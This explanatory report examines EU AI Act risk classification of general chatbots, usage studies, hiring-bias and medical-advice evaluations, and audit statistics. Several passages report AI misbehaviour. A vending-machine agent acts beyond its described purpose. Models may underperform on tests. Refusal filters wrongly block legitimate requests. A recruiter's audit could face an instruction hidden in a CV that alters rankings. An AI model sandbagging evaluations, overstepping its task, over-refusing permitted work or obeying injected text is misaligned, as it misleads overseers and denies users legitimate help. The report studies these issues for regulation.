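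To protect privacy, OpenAI merges rare activities into an "other" category, adds random noise and rounds the shares to three decimal places, so any share below 0.05% would appear as zero. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's title. If one message in 10,000 asked for an assessment of a job applicant, there would be 250,000 such messages a day, but only about ten in a sample of 100,000, and the published share would round to zero. A tiny share in these tables is therefore weak evidence that few applicants are affected, especially since one message can contain 40 CVs.

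Even a reliable count of "recruiting" messages would mix high-risk uses with harmless ones, such as correcting the spelling in a job advert. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, separates the user's goal from the AI's action. For example, a recruiter's goal may be to hire someone while the AI only proofreads a letter. An auditor needs both facts to classify the use under the Act, and would also want to know what the recruiter did with the answer. The employer would hold any record of that.

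A study's results can also depend on the period it covers. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) used a sample from 5 to 12 February, which contained a million conversations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic now samples every day, and it found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Exam marking and graduate recruitment are also seasonal, and a sample from one week in February could miss both.

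Coverage is also uneven. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other multi-step work. The enterprise study excludes personal accounts, rival products and tools that companies build on OpenAI's models, as the technology news site TechInformed points out. A firm that connects a model to its own recruitment software would therefore appear in neither dataset, although this is one of the clearest high-risk uses.

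### Whether a business chooses the use

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared more than 800,000 work messages from American users with the occupations they had stated. The researchers classified 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as writing emails, and 21.8% as typical of the user's own occupation. The other 16.8% concerned tasks from another occupation. Without the generic messages, that share rises to 43.5%, and among human resources staff it was 69%.

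An employer that buys a chatbot for its marketing team therefore can't assume that the team will use it only for marketing. The mismatch was somewhat greater in small workplaces: among users with a typical volume of messages, 18.9% of messages were about another occupation's work in workspaces with two to five seats, compared with 16.3% in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms may have no specialist to ask. If so, the owner of a five-person company with no HR department may be the most likely to ask a chatbot about a job applicant.

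These figures measure departures from a job description, not from a system's intended purpose as the Act defines it. A marketer who uses a chatbot to calculate a budget is doing finance work, but that doesn't change the system's risk category. Ranking job applicants with a chatbot is a high-risk use, even though it is part of a recruiter's job.

According to TechInformed, a US Census Bureau working paper found that workers sometimes used AI for tasks in firms that reported no AI use of their own. Someone answered on behalf of each firm, so the answers probably miss some use that managers do not know about. In some firms, an employee may start using a tool before the employer has chosen a use for it, which complicates the Business Software Alliance's argument that the customer should be responsible because it chooses the high-risk use. The survey covers American firms and does not show whether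 any of these tasks would be high-risk in the EU.

Agents can quickly change how people use a model. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which draws on data up to June 2026, reports that the number of people in recruiting who used Codex each week had grown 41-fold since February. OpenAI does not give the starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown. It classed 32% of recruiting's messages to agents as "system and agent operations", a label that could cover both updating a calendar and screening candidates. But growth on this scale would make a description of typical use written in February unreliable by the summer.

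An agent may also do things that are not in anyone's description of it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system's limits are clear when it goes into use and its risk stays fairly stable afterwards. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. "Running a small shop" described the agent's purpose accurately both times, but an auditor would have learned little about its behaviour from that description.

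### What providers forbid and what they promote

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, a provider's usage policy can keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk category, so its exact wording matters. For example, a policy could exclude a high-risk use by forbidding customers to select job applicants with the chatbot. But if the policy forbids them only to make hiring decisions "without human review", it still permits that use, and under the draft, human review does not change the risk category. A provider with this weaker policy may believe it has dealt with the problem, yet a recruiter could follow the policy and still rank every applicant with the chatbot.

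An auditor should then compare the policy with what the company publishes to attract customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* is a usage study that also serves as a page aimed at businesses. OpenAI presents growing use in recruiting as a sign that agents are spreading through office work, and invites enterprise customers to ask how their usage compares with other firms'. A market surveillance authority could treat the page as evidence that OpenAI promotes its agents to recruiting departments.

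That evidence would be weak on its own. Recruiters also book interviews and update records, and OpenAI's page has no mention of ranking candidates. OpenAI also advises firms to set rules for how people review higher-risk decisions. To sell agents to recruiters without selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to state, wherever it advertises the agents, which recruiting tasks they are for.

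### Whether classifiers reach the right tier

Even if a provider describes a use perfectly, different people might place it in different risk tiers. The best test would be to give the same product files to several lawyers or authorities and count how often they agree. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) instead used one language model to invent AI systems and another to classify them.

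The researchers first turned Articles 5 and 6 into flowcharts by hand. They then had a model write 339 short scenarios, each to fit a risk tier chosen in advance. Each scenario stated a role, intended use, type of system, input data and field. A second, smaller model received each scenario with relevant articles of the Act and had to name the tier.

The table gives three scores. Precision is the share of the second model's labels for a tier that were correct, and recall is the share of that tier's scenarios that the model labeled correctly. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

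| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and placed the other 70 in higher tiers, mostly limited risk. It also failed to classify about ten of the 86 high-risk scenarios as high-risk. The first kind of error creates unnecessary work for companies, but the second is worse for a job applicant because the tool that rejects her could go untested.

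Davvetas and colleagues attribute the difference to the Act, which lists banned and high-risk uses but does not define the two lower tiers. That is plausible, but their own definition is partly to blame. They base the limited tier on Articles 50 and 10, but Article 10 sets data requirements only for high-risk systems. They also asked the second model to weigh privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which is closer to a test of a system's effects than to the test in Article 6. Those instructions could easily lead a model to place a harmless system in too high a tier.

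The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases. Each scenario states one intended use, and none of the paper's examples is a general assistant whose customers decide what it is for. The "correct" answer is the tier that the first model was told to write for, and Davvetas and colleagues accept that legal experts still need to validate the dataset. Even with a single stated use, some scenarios turned out to be ambiguous. One describes a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, which could be high-risk or banned. The scores therefore measure how well one small model reproduced another model's labels, which is weak evidence about whether two national authorities would agree.

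### What the evidence does for each view

This evidence partly supports the Commission's view. People use broadly sold chatbots for many purposes, so it is reasonable to hold a provider to a broad description, and the benchmark suggests that listed uses are easier to recognise than unlisted ones. The view is weakest on written exclusions, because no published usage data show whether customers respect them. Providers could find out by running a classifier for excluded uses over a sample of messages, much as they already do for their economic research.

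That possibility also weakens the industry's argument that providers can't see what customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic classify large samples of conversations without having staff read them, so a provider of their size could at least estimate how often its customers rank applicants. It could not see what the employers do with the rankings. A small company that licenses a model may lack the means to classify conversations this way.

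If the labels in usage data don't reveal decisions about people, the data can't replace an assessment of each deployment, as supporters of the effects view have always maintained. But those supporters also can't use the data to show that general chatbots are doing widespread harm in hiring or education. That evidence would have to come from employers, schools and the people affected.

Usage studies provide the least evidence about the capability view, because they count ordinary requests and the dangers that view addresses are rare. They do confirm that people use the same model for very different purposes, so a single class for each model could not replace the Act's risk tiers.

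### Could the test for intimate imagery work for listed uses?

Under the ban on intimate imagery, an image generator's tier depends on its foreseeable output and its safeguards. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to Annex III, instead of letting the wording of the manual decide whether a system is high-risk. A general chatbot would then be high-risk if ordinary users could reliably get it to rank job applicants or score borrowers and its provider had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

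This approach is attractive because an auditor could test it by submitting 200 ranking requests in different wordings, counting the refusals and repeating the exercise after each update. A provider could not pass by editing its terms of service, and it would matter less if a customer failed to read them. The Commission's draft already comes close to this approach for general chatbots that might give voting advice.

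In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, points out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse instructions for bombs and biological weapons. He concludes that companies can also block high-risk uses, and that paragraph 12 leaves them three honest choices: comply for the high-risk uses, comply for the whole system, or build a version that really excludes those uses.

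A ranked list of ten people is not harmful in itself, so the comparison with weapons is weaker than it looks. Instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a realistic nude image of a colleague is harmful whatever the user intended. But the same request for a ranking could come from an employer choosing whom to interview, a drama teacher casting a play or a student practising for a job in HR. The chatbot has the text of the request but often no information about the decision that follows.

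Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 ask it to rank real applicants for an employer. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 1% of everything else would stop 950 rankings but also refuse 9,990 legitimate requests. Cutting the rate of wrongful refusals to a hundredth of that would reduce them to about 100, but the filter would have to distinguish the employer from the drama teacher. Asking users about their purpose would help with honest ones, but others could ask for a score for each CV separately and sort the scores in a spreadsheet.

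The law also has different aims for different uses. For intimate images made without consent, the aim is to prevent them all, so a safeguard succeeds when it blocks the output. Ranking applicants with AI, however, is lawful if the tool meets the high-risk requirements. abeldantas himself suggests that careful AI grading might be fairer to students than today's methods. If a rule rewarded providers for blocking such uses, schools and employers could have fewer tested tools, and some would switch to a chatbot that doesn't refuse. If "adequate safeguards" instead meant bias tests and accurate instructions, the new rule would largely repeat Articles 9 to 15.

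Open models raise a further difficulty because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. The imagery ban partly addresses this by excluding outputs that require significant technical modification. But a company could build a tool for ranking job applicants on an open model with a short prompt, without modifying the model, so the developer might have to train the model to refuse work the developer is entitled to support.

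Only the Parliament and the Council could add this test to Article 6. The Commission could take the smaller step of saying, in the final text of paragraph 12, that the chatbot's behaviour is evidence of whether a written exclusion is genuine. If a provider's terms exclude hiring but the chatbot ranks applicants on nearly every plain request, the authority would presume that the exclusion does not count. The provider could then answer by showing what else it does to stop such use, such as closing accounts.

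This would work best where the use is clear from the request, as when someone uploads a job description with a batch of CVs or asks which party to vote for. It would work badly for benefits and credit, because either a caseworker or an applicant might ask whether someone with a given income qualifies. For those uses, an authority would still have to rely on the provider's documents and on what it can learn from the organisation that makes the decision.

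## What a test of the model shows about a particular use

Developers publish test results for their models. How useful those results are for a particular product depends on how much of the model's behaviour stays the same once it is built into that product. In studies of medical advice and hiring, that behaviour changed a great deal, sometimes because of one extra paragraph in a prompt.

### What belongs to the model and what to the setting

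Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, take three terms from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models:

- A capability is something a model can do in any setting, such as write code.
- A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as invent facts or treat groups of people differently.
- An affordance is something the setting makes possible or encourages. It arises from the model, the interface and the users together.

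Comparing two CVs is a capability of the model, so both the email tool and the CV-ranking tool from the earlier example have it. Only the ranking tool has a button that sorts 500 applicants and hides all but the top 20. That button is an affordance, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the same idea as a formula:

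B = f(M, S, C)

The behaviour of a finished system depends on the model, on what the builder adds, such as prompts, memory, tools and retrieved documents, and on the context, including the users, the task and the human oversight. Two clinical tools could use the same model and still behave differently. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one might answer immediately, while the other asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies and gives no definite answer until it has them. Testing the model alone can't show this difference.

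Vishwarupe and colleagues also compared 180 transcripts from three leading models in four set-ups. In one set-up, a prompt instructed the model to help users check its answers. With this prompt, one model reached the top score for such help, while another did not improve. A provider that replaces its licensed model therefore can't assume its old prompt will still work.

### What common benchmarks leave out

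A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Prandi and colleagues checked 194,955 questions from six benchmarks against the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the Code. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set, because its labels matched the experts' labels most closely.

On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to invent facts, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count towards both. Only 31 questions dealt with cyberattacks and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

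These low numbers exaggerate the gap in what developers test. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the biosecurity test SecureBio, although their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the most common public question sets provide little information about the dangers the Code covers.

The benchmarks are also weak evidence about hiring. More than four in five of the questions on invented facts came from MMLU, an exam-style test of academic and professional knowledge, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as an invention. BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in ambiguous situations, supplied 96.4% of the questions on discrimination. A good BBQ score is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how the model would rank 500 nurses for a job.

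Vishwarupe and colleagues reviewed 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. A recruiter needs that help to catch the ranking tool's mistakes.

### A right answer may not be repeatable

A single score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and asked 18 models each question six times. The models had no tools and no system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model).

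The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

For one question that a model answers correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

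C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. If the model is right five times out of six, this gives 5/15, or one third, although its single-try score is 83%. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions. One unsteady question therefore reduces the whole family's score to a third, even if the model never misses the other three.

If errors fell at random, a model with a single-try score of 97% would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better because their errors clustered. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions, and different companies' models often failed the same one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An auditor of the ranking tool should therefore repeat each test CV and also vary it, for example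 by changing the order of its sections.

Product teams can also choose how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the 16-answer measure at its highest setting but 74.3% at its low setting, while its single-try score fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%. A recruitment firm that picks the low setting to save money could get a much less consistent product and see little sign of it in the usual headline score. The effect differs between models, since Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings, so the firm would have to test its own configuration.

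None of these figures is an error rate for hiring. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested their consistency.

### Medical advice: the same models with real users

The largest gap between a model's performance in tests and its performance in use appeared when members of the public asked for medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the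 relevant medical conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever it normally would at home. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another model simulated the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
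|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, only 34% of them correct, and users were poor at choosing among them. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a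 bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The models mostly passed when tested on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users' success rate was below 20%. The simulated patients succeeded more often than real people, and their results for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's results in the same scenarios.

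The models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining an illness they did not have. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms might close much of the gap, but Bean and colleagues do not assume that a model with better exam scores would get better results with users.

Other trials had different results with different users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those who used a model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had AI assistance and for 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant, and the trial found no sign that the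 assistance was unsafe.

Medical students may have gained more than the public because they know which symptoms matter, although the trials also used different models and tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results may not transfer to another model, another task or less experienced users. A hospital could not rely on the student trial to show that the same chatbot would be safe for patients to use.

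### Hiring: what one more paragraph can do

In hiring, the text of a prompt can change a model's recommendation before a recruiter sees it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates with real IT résumés. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a short prompt, interview rates were nearly the same across these groups.

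The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. For Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

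The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers used an older Claude model because the newer one rejected almost everybody. Reading a model's reasoning didn't reveal the effect. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

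A larger study a year later found smaller gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. The newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap by race or gender, but the older Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

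These results suggest that some newer models are fairer, at least with a simple prompt. They don't refute Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts included the firm's name, the job and the location, but no description of company culture and no instruction to be selective. GPT-5.4 mini might stay neutral with those additions, but somebody would have to test it.

Part of the tendency comes from the model. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others, although individual models differed. The researchers compared ten models before and after this training and found that it amplified all three effects.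 A recruitment firm therefore has good reason to test for disability as well as race and gender.

The direction of bias can still change with the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six open models. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the prompts stated each candidate's gender or race outright. The job titles also changed in the main gender test, so the wording may not explain the whole effect. Employers write their own adverts, so a model's developer cannot test them all in advance.

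An audit also needs names that suit the country where the employer is hiring. American lists of Black-sounding and white-sounding names would be of little use to an employer in Warsaw. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used twelve male and twelve female Japanese names to test hiring in Japan, and a European employer could similarly use names associated with minorities in its own country.

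### What carries over to the product

Finding a fault in a model is better evidence about a product built on it than finding none. If the model marks down disabled candidates, the provider of a ranking tool that uses it should assume the tool does too, until a test shows otherwise. But if the model shows no racial gap with a short prompt, the provider still has to test its own longer prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models can underperform in tests, so even a low score for a dangerous ability is not conclusive.

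The table applies this to the ranking tool.

| Evidence | Does it carry over from the model? | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the training data | Yes, for the same version of the model | Whether the data cover the relevant languages and occupations |
| Known failure modes | Yes, as faults to expect | Whether the tool prevents them |
| Security weaknesses | Yes, as faults to expect | Whether an instruction hidden in a CV changes the ranking |
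| Error rates | No | How often the tool rejects good applicants in the employer's own data |
| Differences between groups | Only as a hint | Whether scores change with the candidate's apparent group, using the real prompt and advert |
| Users' reliance on the output | No | How often recruiters notice a wrong ranking |
| Effects of prompts, tools and retrieved documents | No | Whether results change when the provider changes any of these |

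The documentation that Article 53(1)(b) requires gives the provider basic facts about the training data, and testers can use known failure modes to decide what to test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines whether OpenAI's health product had inherited two weaknesses that earlier studies had found in general models. Those models' advice changed with a patient's race or sex, and reassurance from family or friends could push it towards less urgent care.

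How much people rely on a tool needs its own test because they may not correct the tool's bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice. Even when the advice was moderately biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

Developers could make their results easier to reuse by stating what they tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators require an explicit statement of which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions an evaluation covers. A recruitment firm could then see, for example, that a developer had tested only English CVs without retrieved documents, and concentrate its own tests on its Polish CVs and its document search.

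### Does every employer have to repeat the tests?

If 1,000 employers used the same ranking tool and each tested its model for knowledge of chemical weapons, each would pay for the same answer. Most would do the test badly, since few employers have the skills. Small firms also have too few CVs to detect subtle discrimination. If a firm swaps the names on 20 CVs, a gap of three percentage points would, on average, change less than one decision. A firm that sees no change might wrongly conclude that the tool is fair and stop looking, which could be worse than not testing.

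Some evidence supports central testing. Wang and colleagues found similar tendencies in models from every developer they examined, and Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail the same questions. A developer or a public body could collect such cases once and share them with everyone.

This is a convincing case against repeating model tests, but it does not remove the need to test the product. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the two as complementary: benchmarks can help to explain a model's failures, while tests of the whole workflow inform the decision to deploy it. The ranking tool's provider can run most of the workflow tests once for all its customers, using pairs of invented CVs with many different adverts and company descriptions. (An employer that has become the provider itself would need the technical access described in Article 25(2).)

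An employer that uses the tool but didn't build it could then run the provider's test with its own job advert, check some CVs in the languages its applicants use, and find out whether its recruiters open the files of people the tool ranks low.

Bean and colleagues recommend tests with real users before any public deployment in healthcare. These tests are more expensive, but a provider could run them once for each type of user instead of once for each clinic. Similarly, a city council that adopts another city's benefits chatbot with the same model version, prompt and documents could reuse most of the first city's results and test again where its claimants differ, for example because more of them write in Arabic.

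## Setting the depth of an audit by use and by who is exposed

A product's tier determines which checks the law requires, but not how thorough they should be. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy whether a tool ranks 30 applicants or 20,000, and the Act does not require testing whether a customer chatbot's answers are correct. To decide how much more to do, an auditor needs to know what others have already checked, whom an error would hurt, and how many tests are needed to support a claim about the error rate.

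### Three layers, two of them reusable

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed auditing at three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it, and an application audit examines a finished product.

| Layer | What the auditor checks | Access needed | Reusable for other products? | What the Act requires |
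|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Quality management, records of design choices, who answers for failures | Documents, staff, facilities | Yes, until the company changes how it works | A quality management system for providers of high-risk systems |
| Model | Performance, robustness, truthfulness, how easily someone can extract training data | The model and its training data, as the developer has them | Yes, for the same version | Evaluation only for models with systemic risk |
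| Application | Whether the purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the output affects people | Often only the product and its public documents | Mostly not | Articles 9 to 15 for high-risk systems; mainly transparency for others |

The application audit has two parts. In the first, the auditor compares the product's purpose with the law and the model's known limits. In the second, she ignores the stated purpose and looks only at how the output affects people. Mökander and colleagues place discrimination mainly in the application layer because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. The hiring studies support that choice, since adding one paragraph to a prompt created a gap between groups.

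"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" proposes making governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models and using application audits more selectively. The Act does nearly the opposite, since it requires a full check of every high-risk product but an evaluation of only the most capable models. A start-up that builds a ranking tool on a smaller model may therefore find no model audit to reuse and have to run more tests itself.

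Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, develop the idea for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. They propose four levels of assurance:

- At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system through a programming interface and takes most of the company's statements on trust.
- At the second, auditors spend months, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests.
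- The third is continuous oversight over several years, with full access to the models.
- The fourth is meant to catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources.

Brundage and colleagues consider only the first two levels feasible in the near term. The levels would be excessive for an employer with a chatbot subscription, but two of the ideas behind them suit any audit. An audit report should state how far the auditor relied on the company's unverified claims and under what conditions the report's conclusions expire.

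### Five questions about the people affected

Mökander and colleagues leave open which applications deserve an audit. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, which the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, are a good starting point. Nothing obliges an auditor to use them, but they suggest five questions:

1. How many people does the system affect?
2. Did they choose to use it, and could they realistically avoid it?
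3. How vulnerable are they in relation to the organisation that uses it, for example because of age, poverty or lack of knowledge?
4. Can someone reverse the harm? Article 7 does not allow the Commission to treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.
5. Can the people affected notice an error and contest it? Article 7 mentions redress but not noticing, although nobody can contest an error they don't know about.

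Some of these questions overlap with legal duties. Deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under *Article 27* of the AI Act will already have some of the answers. Providers of high-risk systems must consider how their systems are likely to affect under-18s and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

The answer to the fifth question strongly affects how much testing a system needs. A customer who gets the wrong delivery date finds out when the parcel fails to arrive, so complaints help the auditor find errors. But an applicant who receives a standard rejection letter can't tell whether the tool ranked them correctly, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from a lack of complaints.

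Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a regulator might put severity first. An auditor with a fixed budget can do the same, and do the expensive work of measuring probability only for systems that could cause severe harm.

Two systems in the same risk tier can need very different audits. Suppose a furniture shop uses AI to decide who may pay for a sofa in instalments, and a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. Both tools assess people's creditworthiness, so both are high-risk. The shop may score 100,000 people a year and the bank only 5,000, but the bank's tool needs more demanding accuracy tests because a couple refused a mortgage may lose the house they hoped to buy, while a shopper can save up or buy a cheaper sofa. Both tools need tests for discrimination, because a refusal on ethnic grounds is a serious harm whatever the person wanted to buy.

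A system outside the high-risk tier can need a more serious audit than some systems inside it. Annex III has no entry for a companion chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers every evening. Unless the chatbot is banned, for example for exploiting people's vulnerabilities, its provider has mainly transparency duties. Yet some of these teenagers depend on it, and they may not recognise bad advice about self-harm. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that audits of frontier developers should cover.

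### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an auditor sees no failures, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

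p ≈ 3/n

The table gives the exact upper bounds, rounded, along with the bounds when one test fails.

| Tests | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

As the first row shows, a system that passes all ten tests could still fail a quarter of the time, so a provider should not report its failure rate as zero.

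The tests must be independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each one twice, she has 300 prompts. But if the three versions of a question always pass or fail together, she has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%.

The tests must also come from the population that will use the system, because the formula applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor sampled. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests in German, which gives a bound of 0.1%. If a fifth of its customers write in Turkish and it fails 5% of the time in that language, its true failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the bound. Testing another 3,000 German questions would make the figure look more precise but no more accurate.

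Even a random sample can include too few people from a small group to show how often the system fails them. If one customer in 20 uses a screen reader, a sample of 300 conversations will include about 15 with such customers. If none of those 15 shows a failure, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above 18%. To rule out a failure rate above 1% for these customers, the auditor needs about 300 of their conversations, all without a failure.

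Red-team prompts cannot go into the calculation because testers choose them expecting trouble, so they are not a random sample. Auditors can use them to prove that a fault exists, but not to estimate how often ordinary users will meet it.

### The missing threshold

The formula gives the number of tests for a chosen failure rate, but someone still has to choose the rate. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable" and that the provider test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it gives no number. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that a provider may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For most Annex III systems, the provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

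Lawyers raised this problem before the Act was final. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the original proposal's approach unworkable. It recommended reasonableness and cost-benefit tests, guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more mathematical answer. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The provider would then use statistical tests to show that its system stays below that limit. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

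Their tests make many small random changes to an input that the system handles correctly, and record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. The tester uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often such a change would cause an error, then repeats this for many inputs, averages the estimates and adds a margin for sampling error.

Separating the two decisions is the best part of the proposal. A company that chooses its own threshold after seeing its results can always pass. If the threshold were public, anyone could repeat the test and prove the company wrong.

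The method suits a general-purpose chatbot less well. It needs confidence scores, which an auditor who sees only the chatbot's text does not have. It also assumes that these scores follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when testers add typing errors. In one exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but without the bell curve there is no formal guarantee. The certificate would not cover fairness or deliberate attacks, and it would lapse if the system's use changed.

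Their worked example, a car's emergency brake, is an illustration, not the certification of a real product. Sampling alone also cannot realistically meet the example's target, because Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to reduce the margin for sampling error to one in a billion with 99% confidence.

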